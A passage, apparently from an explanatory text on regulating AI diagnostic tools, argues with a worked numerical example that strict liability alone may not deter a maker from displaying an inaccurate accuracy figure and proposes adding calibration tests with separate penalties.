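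Strict liability does not always reward honesty either. If a display of 69% led hospitals to check more scans and catch 40 of the 50 errors, the maker's compensation bill would fall to €20,000. Adding €30,000 in lost sales, the maker would pay €50,000 in total, half the cost of an honest report, and hospitals would pay for the extra checks. Regular calibration tests would expose the inaccurate figure. Lawmakers who want both compensation and honest figures therefore have good reason to combine strict liability with calibration tests. Compensation would not depend on the number displayed, and numbers that fail the test would carry a separate penalty.
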